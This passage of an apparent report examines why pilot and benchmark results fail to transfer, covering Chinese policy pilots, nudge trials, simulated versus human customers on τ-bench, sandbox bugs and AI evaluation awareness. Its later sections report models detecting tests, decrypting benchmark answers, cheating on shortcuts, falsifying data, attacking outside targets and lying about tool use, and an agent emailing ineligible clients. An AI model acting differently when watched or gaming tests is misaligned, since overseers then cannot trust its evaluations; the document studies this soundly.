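Politicians' careers and connections partly explain the tilt towards richer places. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher probability of promotion for local politicians, and cities joined more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. Ministries assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province after getting a new minister who had once worked there. According to Wang and Yang, conflicting incentives within the political hierarchy could account for nearly half of the tilt.

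Local governments also tried harder during a pilot. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant policy area by about 5%, but spending did not rise similarly when policies went national. The central government did not fully allow for these advantages. If a pilot county's land revenue doubled from a windfall unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

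One experiment let provinces manage county finances directly, bypassing the cities in between. The early sites were mostly richer counties, and their economies benefited. Poorer counties did worse, and the projected net effect for the whole country was about zero. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it nationwide.

Across the policies that went national, the effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the pilot sites. This estimate comes from a 2021 draft of an article published in 2025, and it reflects differences in places, effort and implementation, not just site selection. Wang and Yang also cite research that found little site selection in trials of cash transfers and microcredit by two large research networks.

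### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves people's options and financial incentives essentially unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 74 nudges from 26 published trials with 241 nudges from 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that test nudges with US government agencies. On average, the published nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, while those from the nudge units raised it by 1.4 points.

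DellaVigna and Linos attribute 60 to 70% of the difference to selective publication. They estimate that a trial with no significant result is a tenth as likely to be written up and published as one with a significant result. Correcting for this bias reduces the journal average from 8.7 to 3.9 points. The nudge units' average does not have the bias, because they kept records of every trial. Wang and Yang cite an earlier draft of the DellaVigna and Linos paper as evidence of a large loss at scale, which is how the uncorrected difference looks.

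Small trials make the bias worse. The typical published nudge trial had 484 people in its treatment group, and the typical nudge-unit trial had about 10,000. Given this difference in precision, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant in a typical published trial, but only about 0.6 points in a typical nudge-unit trial. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the typical published trial produces a significant positive result only when chance pushes the estimate to roughly three times the true effect.

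Most of the remaining 2.5 points comes from differences in the nudges. Academic researchers more often met people in person or redesigned the choice, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. That leaves little for site effects to explain, although the data cannot rule them out, because the nudge units did not repeat the academic nudges exactly and the corrected journal average is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 7.6 points.

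Vendors of AI agents could create the same bias by publishing only their successful pilots. Testing at more varied sites would not remove this bias, but a complete register of pilots, including failed ones, would correct it.

### Why effects shrink at scale

John List and Omar Al-Ubaydli, who have studied this problem with several co-authors, call the change in a programme's benefits as it expands the "voltage effect". In Al-Ubaydli's model, as List describes it, the closer a trial is to the target setting in its people, place, time and available choices, the more similar the responses should be. They give five reasons why benefits shrink, most of which could also affect AI agents.

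Organisations expand the programmes that did best in trials, and some of those did well by luck. A firm that tries ten agents in short pilots and buys the one with the highest score should therefore expect it to score lower afterwards, even if the pilot tasks were typical of its work.

The people or places in a trial may also respond better than those added later, as happened at Opower's first sites and in China's richer counties. Hand-picked tasks create the same problem in an agent pilot.

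Even when the tasks in a trial are typical, the conditions can be unusually favourable, as they were with World Vision's closer monitoring and the Chinese counties' extra spending. In an agent pilot, the vendor may have engineers on site who repair a broken connection within the hour. A keen sponsor in management may also get the agent quick access to data and persuade staff to cooperate.

Finding 18,000 good teachers is harder than finding 64, so average quality may fall as a programme grows. Software avoids this problem because a vendor can run the same model at a thousand firms without any loss of quality, if it keeps the version, tools and permissions the same. However, the employees who check the agent's work still vary from firm to firm. Teachers' different weaknesses partly average out across schools, but an agent that misreads a date format will probably misread it wherever that format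 is used.

A large programme can also change the conditions it operates in. Wilke and Humphreys (2019), in *Field Experiments, Theory, and External Validity*, note that field experiments tend to test small versions of a programme, while effects on the wider economy may appear only at full scale. The Kenyan union's reaction was a political effect of this kind. Employees might help with a small agent pilot but resist once the firm announces that agents will replace jobs. Fraudsters have much more reason to study a refund agent used by thousands of shops than one used by a single shop.

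Costs can also rise with scale. In Kenya, the higher salary increased the share of months in which a school had its contract teacher by about 12 percentage points, which suggests that a ministry hiring thousands of teachers might have to pay more. This matters less for AI agents, because the thousandth copy of a model need not cost more to run than the first, but the specialists who connect it to a firm's systems may still be scarce.

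### Testing the larger programme in the first trial

List's remedy is to include the conditions of the full programme in the first trial. An ordinary A/B test compares a group without the programme to a group that gets it, often in its best form. *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas* (Fatchen, List and Pagnotta, 2025) describes "Option C" as an extension of this design that addresses scalability from the start. The paper uses early education as a test case for having AI suggest which scaling conditions to try.

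Kenya's trial already had much of this structure. The schools without an extra teacher were option A, World Vision's schools were option B, and the ministry's schools were option C, because the ministry would run the national programme. But splitting a fixed number of schools into three groups instead of two makes each group smaller and the comparisons less precise, which is one reason the Kenyan results are uncertain.

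A company could test an agent in the same way by randomly dividing its offices into three groups. The first would work without the agent. The second would use it with the vendor's engineers on call. The third would use it on every task that comes in, with only the normal help desk and ordinary reviewers. Suppose the agent raises the share of invoices closed on time by 12 percentage points with the engineers and by 4 points without them. The company should then plan on 4 points for its other offices. A pilot that loosens supervision in steps tests one of these conditions, but usually without a comparison group.

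Option C cannot reproduce reactions that arise only once a programme is large. The Kenyan trial captured the union's response because the government began the national expansion before the pilot had finished.

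## Simulated customers and homes compared with real ones

The trials so far took place in real households, schools and offices. Sandbox tests of AI agents often use simulated users and devices instead. In 2026 several research groups measured how much this matters by repeating simulated tests with real people or devices.

### How τ-bench works

Much of this work uses the customer-service tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The airline part has 50 tasks and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets tools for reading and changing the database, and a written policy with rules such as allowing customers to exchange only orders that have arrived. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

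In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has to identify her, look up her order, apply the policy, explain the options and make the change she chooses.

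When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program computes the score:

r = r(action) × r(output)

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome, here that the agent has returned the water bottle and changed nothing else. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contained the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise each factor is 0, so the agent succeeds only if it gets both right. To make sure each task had only one correct outcome, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never solved. They warn that a score of 1 may not be enough for real success, because an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still score 1.

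A company that handles millions of conversations also needs an agent to be consistent. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or 54%. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%.

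The customer's instructions and the database stay the same in every attempt, so the attempts differ only because language models generate text partly at random. A high pass^k therefore means the agent is consistent with one kind of simulated customer, but the agent may still be inconsistent across the range of people who contact a real shop.

### People in the simulated customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to play the customer in a chat window. The participants read the same task instructions as a simulated user, and three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 language models in the customer's role, keeping the agent (GPT-5.2) and the scoring the same.

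The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. That 14-point gap was the largest among the 31 simulators, so a typical simulator overstated success by less. The agent succeeded less often than it did with people when the customer was one of four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

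The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they come from word lists and simple text patterns. In one task, for example, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human customer typed a name and postcode correctly but got an error, tried a user ID, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, explained everything in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

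Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode" by volunteering information, staying patient and rarely pushing back. Later evidence supports only part of this explanation. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked whether simulators follow their instructions to withhold information until the agent asks for it. They tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven simulators on 375 tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and banking. Its average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, so the choice of simulator still matters with newer agents.

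In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information too early. Early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation, but it did not clearly make the test easier to pass. The success rate was on average 4 percentage points lower in conversations with early disclosure, though the direction of the difference varied between simulators and domains. The simulated customer's patience and accuracy in following instructions may do more than early disclosure to raise the success rate.

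A simulator can also sound unlike a person and still predict results fairly well. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and survey answers into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. GPT-4o had one of the least human styles, but on success rates at five levels of task difficulty it differed from people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also found that the simulators with the most faithful behaviour were not always the best at reproducing outcomes.

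Asking a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues call this a small initial experiment that does not rule out that a better prompt could work.

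### When the score and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers often contradicted the automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a score of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost the same whether the score was 0 or 1.

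The customer's judgment is sometimes less reliable than the score, because a customer who cannot see the database may leave satisfied after the agent has sent a refund to the wrong card. The two measures can also disagree when both are reasonable. If the policy forbids a refund, an agent that refuses one has done its job, but the customer leaves without the money. Of the conversations in which participants said that policy had prevented the task, 81% had a score of 1.

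Faulty tasks make some scores wrong. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that even after revisions, τ-bench contains tasks with no solution or no fixed correct outcome. Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks for people and simulators, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but faulty tasks can still shift the 63.6% figure.

A shop can count the refunds its agent processes correctly by checking its database, but it has to ask customers to learn whether it risks losing them. Simulated customers' answers are a poor substitute. When GPT-5.1 filled in a customer survey, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%.

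### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulators represent some customers better than others. They used only the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people.

The first experiment changed only the model simulating the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

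For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels, from no successes in five attempts to five, and picked three tasks at each level. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks. The researchers then calculated an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|

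Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the conversations with people. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an overstatement at one level cannot cancel an understatement at another. An error of zero would mean simulated and human success rates matched at every level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Simulation both understated and overstated the agent's success with people. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

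Chance may explain part of the first gap. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap. Tasks that happen to score 60% in five attempts should, if anything, move towards the average of about 68% for all retail tasks when repeated, but people did far worse.

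These results do not necessarily conflict with the higher simulated success that Zhou and colleagues found. Because the 18 tasks were spread evenly over the six levels, their simulated success rate averages exactly 50%. The American participants averaged 45.2%, so the simulator slightly overstated success here too. The size and even the direction of the total error depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a test contains only tasks from the hardest level and the 60% level. If one-fifth are from the hardest level, simulation overstates success by about 11 percentage points (0.8 × 21.0 − 0.2 × 30.8). If 70% are, it understates success by about 15 points.

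The studies also used different agents, and Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which an automated judge rated the participant's role-playing as good. This filter may have removed some of the carelessness and confusion that a real shop's customers would show, so the success rate with them could be lower than 63.6%.

Within the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. A simulated average of 50% was therefore within 1 point of the real success rate for Standard American English speakers, but more than 10 points too high for African American Vernacular English speakers.

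The dialect gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, but that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The researchers recruited white speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of AAVE, so the study cannot separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups. Among younger adults, the differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

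The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and the agent alone caused 24.5%, compared with 40% and 48.9% in simulation. A developer who reads only simulated failures would learn a lot about the agent's mistakes, but less about how to help a customer who has misunderstood something or left out a detail.

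### Customers who can walk away

The participants in both studies were playing assigned roles. Someone told to return a water bottle does not give up halfway because it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used data from customers with their own money at stake: 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents at a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a payment.

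Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a point and asked it for the parent's next message. A second language model then rated the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying. For parents who eventually paid, the ratings were similar on average. For parents who never paid, the model classified 25.1% of real messages and 13.5% of simulated ones as showing resistance, and 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones as considering the offer. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

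Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient almost eliminated the average error. But this instruction made all the simulated customers more reluctant, so the simulated buyers were now too hesitant. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this error.

Such errors could lead a company to choose the wrong sales tactics. After a sales pitch, the parent considered the offer in 75.2% of simulated replies but only 45.3% of real ones, so pitching looks more effective in simulation than it is. The evidence comes from one unusual service and relies on a language model to interpret short messages. Chen tested only single replies, and errors might grow or shrink over a whole simulated conversation.

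### Lights that were still on

Real devices can behave differently from a simulation simply because they take time to respond. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) replayed scenarios from SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, on real lights and observed them with a camera. Before each session, the researchers tested whether the camera could distinguish "on" from "off". If it could not, they recorded no verdict instead of assuming that the simulator was right.

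Their main measure is the false clearance risk:

FCR = Pr(fails on the real device | passes in the simulator)

The risk is the share of scenarios passed in the simulator that fail in reality, like the share of patients with a clean test result who turn out to be ill. Because scenarios that fail in the simulator do not count, a simulator that passes almost nothing could have a low risk and still be useless. Zhan and colleagues therefore also report the number of passes and missing verdicts.

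In the main experiment, 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator. The researchers applied four checks to the same trials on the real lights.

| Check on the real light | Failures in 240 trials | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| System reports the command complete at the specified moment | 240 | 100% |
| Software reports the correct state | 20 | 8.3% |
| Camera sees the correct state | 42 | 17.5% |
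| Light is in the correct state after settling | 0 | 0% |

All 42 failures on camera came from checks made no more than a quarter of a second after a command to turn a light off. The light was still on at the check but went off afterwards. The researchers chose lights because failure is harmless, but the delay could matter if an agent starts its next step assuming that a motor or heater has already stopped. The pattern was similar when an AI agent planned the actions itself, with 12 failures on camera and none after settling in 32 trials.

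The brief failures were regular enough to predict. Zhan and colleagues grouped their earlier trials by type of check, direction (on or off) and path (the chain of devices involved). They estimated each group's risk of failure as (k + ½) / (n + 1), where k is the number of failures among n passes. The added ½ keeps the estimate above zero when a group has had no failures, so 0 failures in 10 passes gives an estimated risk of 4.5%.

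They fixed these estimates before testing a path they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. In all eleven sessions (132 trials), the forecasts were more accurate than a baseline that did not distinguish between checks.

Curtains kept the lighting steady in the last eight sessions, and in seven of them a simple lookup table of how quickly each device had responded to each command did even better. Six of those eight sessions produced identical results trial by trial, so they provide less evidence than six independent sessions would. All eleven sessions took place in one home, with devices of a kind the researchers had already timed.

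A second simulator did not help find the failures. Zhan and colleagues compared its verdicts with SimuHome's on 160 of the earlier trials, and the verdicts matched whenever both simulators produced one. The second simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it produced no verdict on 40 trials with a faster check. Requiring both simulators to pass a scenario reduced the false clearance risk on camera from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because those 40 trials dropped out. Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence if both leave out the same delay.

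The researchers also repeated the audit at two other sites, with 120 trials in an office and 80 software-only trials in a second home. They found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled state at either site. The completion check had failed every time in the first home, so a forecast based on that home alone would have been wrong at both new sites. Zhan and colleagues explain that the control software at the new sites updates a device's reported state only after the device confirms the change. Like a utility's ownership in the Opower trials, this is a site characteristic that reweighting cannot correct for.

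The replications did not test the other two results. The cameras at the new sites could not time events to a fraction of a second, so nobody knows whether the lights there also stayed on briefly. The researchers did not try their forecasts there either.

### Faults inside the sandbox

A sandbox is software, and a bug in it can change what an agent does without producing an error message. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built a simulated Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contacts. The agent's job was to email quarterly updates to clients who met certain legal conditions. Pilot runs contained four faults:

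- A search in an unfamiliar format returned an empty list, so the agent concluded that nobody matched.
- A search with a misspelled field name returned the whole database, although the agent had asked for a filtered list.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, which hid the agent's own mistakes.
- Broad searches returned only the fifty contacts with the best paperwork, so the agent could not reach many of the people it was not allowed to email.

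The last fault made the agent look safer than it was. No automatic test caught it, and Voroshilov found it only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. The paper recommends testing the tools with deliberately awkward requests before collecting any data.

Scoring errors can also inflate success rates unnoticed. τ-bench's scoring program determines the correct outcome by resetting the database and running the reference solution, then leaves the result in place. The first score is unaffected because the program records the agent's result beforehand. But if a researcher's own software scores the conversation again later, it compares the reference solution's result with itself. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports that correcting this error in 4,320 conversations reduced the success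 rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points depending on the agent, and the correction changed which agent ranked first.

Such faults are easier to miss in a sandbox than in a business, where a customer who gets the wrong refund is likely to complain. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### What sandboxes are good for

Voroshilov's study also illustrates why researchers use sandboxes. Once the faults were fixed, every run used the same contacts and the same six messages from a manager who wanted more people to hear from the firm. Only the agent's instructions differed. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions specified who was eligible. When they described its job only as helping with client communications, it did so in 13 of 15 runs and contacted up to 220 people. The sandbox delivered none of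 these emails. Sending such marketing emails without consent can be a crime in Hong Kong, so no firm could have run this comparison on real clients.

The result matters for external validity because test designers usually describe a task more carefully than a busy firm does. Voroshilov tested one invented firm and mainly one model, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* compares matched test conditions to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same airflow. The test shows which wing does better in that airflow, but doesn't guarantee the same result in untested weather. This control also lets researchers measure pass^8, because a simulated customer can bring the same problem eight times to a shop with no record of the previous visits.

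Simulating clients or shops gives evaluators the control they need to grade an agent, but it can leave out part of the real job. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build customer-service agents for a simulated client. To make the results checkable, it ensures that every policy fact is either in a document or known to the client. Real clients have undocumented and contradictory requirements, and the benchmark does not measure whether an agent notices such gaps.

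A simulator that distorts success rates can still rank agents correctly if its errors are about the same for all of them. Neither of the two studies in which people played customers could test whether the errors are that similar, because the people in each study talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues also tried a second agent, but only with simulated customers.

They propose that developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Developers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. They would also use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to evaluate it, since a simulator may match only the people it was tuned on. Seshadri and colleagues add that the people should come from varied backgrounds and that developers should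 report results for several simulators. For physical devices, Zhan and colleagues suggest ending each audit with one of three decisions: accept the simulator's pass, withhold judgment because evidence is missing, or investigate because real failures have appeared.

The human sample must be large enough to detect the gap being studied. With 100 independent conversations and a success rate near 64%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points. That is enough to detect the largest gap that Zhou and colleagues found, but not a gap of 5 points. Comparing two groups of customers takes more people. With 100 conversations in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, too wide to reliably detect an 11-point gap between dialect groups.

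## Agents that can tell a test from real use

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that this makes participants in laboratory experiments look more generous than they are elsewhere. They wrote the value a person gets from an action as a sum:

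U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the money that action a brings at stakes v. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which also depends on the social norm n and on how closely others scrutinise the person, s. Because s affects only M, closer scrutiny pushes people away from the action that pays most and towards the one that looks right.

List compared how sports card dealers behaved in a laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At the show, where List sent undercover buyers to the same kind of dealers, price had little to do with quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back.

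Anonymity had a similar effect in a dictator game, where 46% of players gave away at least $3 of their $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result. Players who are promised unusual secrecy may also conclude that the experimenter expects them to be selfish. Natural field experiments avoid both this problem and the effect of being observed.

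Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A model may also underperform on purpose or exploit the test to get a higher score.

There is much stronger evidence that models can recognise tests than that they act differently in them, or that any difference is large enough to mislead someone deciding whether to use the model. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, or may change it too little to affect that decision.

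### How well models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask which one it came from. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

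Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The model's score for each transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

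Small differences in score, however, are weak evidence that one model recognises tests better than another. The questions that worked best for one model could work badly for another, and using the same set for all of them lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. Which AI model had taken part in a real conversation also explained 11% of the variation in scores for those conversations, when it should have explained none. Asking models directly probably gives an upper limit on how well they recognise tests unprompted, since the question raises a possibility that may otherwise never come up.

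Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to see whether it mentions being tested unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes results from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs, and in 50.6% when Astra reasoned for longest. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7%.

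How often models mention an evaluation depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned one in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. To detect this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on six models all separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

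### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Experiments that manipulate models' awareness of being tested give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened the internal signals of test awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the answers barely changed. A model may therefore remark that it is being tested without the remark influencing what it does next.

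In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that called the environment part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but cut cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one environment.

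A model's belief about the purpose of a test may matter more than its belief that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective shifted the rate in the opposite direction. The line that peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so it may have hinted at the objective.

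An agent that recognises a test can also get a score that overstates its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Users' questions come with no answer key, so those successes are weak evidence of how well the model would search in real use.

### Whether the change could mislead a decision

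Hsu and Arnesen provide the most direct evidence because they compared tests with similar situations in real use. All six models they studied had lower success rates in the safety tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A developer relying on these tests would have thought the models less safe than they were. Levitt and List's theory predicts the opposite for people under scrutiny.

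Astra's evaluators could not tell in which direction their results might be wrong. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra was highly aware of being tested and Apollo had three days for testing.

An agent that recognizes a test may also behave worse than it would in real use. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake, the test overstated the danger, but the institute has not yet established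 whether it did.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 links internal signs of this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's results.

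*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, which put the validity of the results in doubt.

### Replaying real conversations

The main remedy is to build tests from records of real use, which give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method OpenAI uses. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages to an existing model, keep each conversation through that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of replies showing each kind as a forecast, and after release they compare it with the rate in real conversations.

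The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To check whether the replayed conversations looked real, it had GPT-5.2 produce replies in real, replayed and test settings. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then classified the transcripts, and a monitor looked for reasoning about grading or oversight.

| Setting | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
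|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics exam) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The replays were about as hard to recognise as real use, whereas ordinary tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions and other obvious features of format. But GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started, and an unreleased model has to continue an older model's. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages, so a new model might notice that it hadn't started the conversation.

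### How accurate the forecasts were

Replays were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, in which neither model produced any extremist content on the test.

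Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows four of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

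Calculator hacking means that a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. Across all 20 categories, the replays were more accurate than that assumption in 11, but no more accurate on average. They did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the more accurate forecast in 8 of 11 comparisons, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but after GPT-5.4's release.

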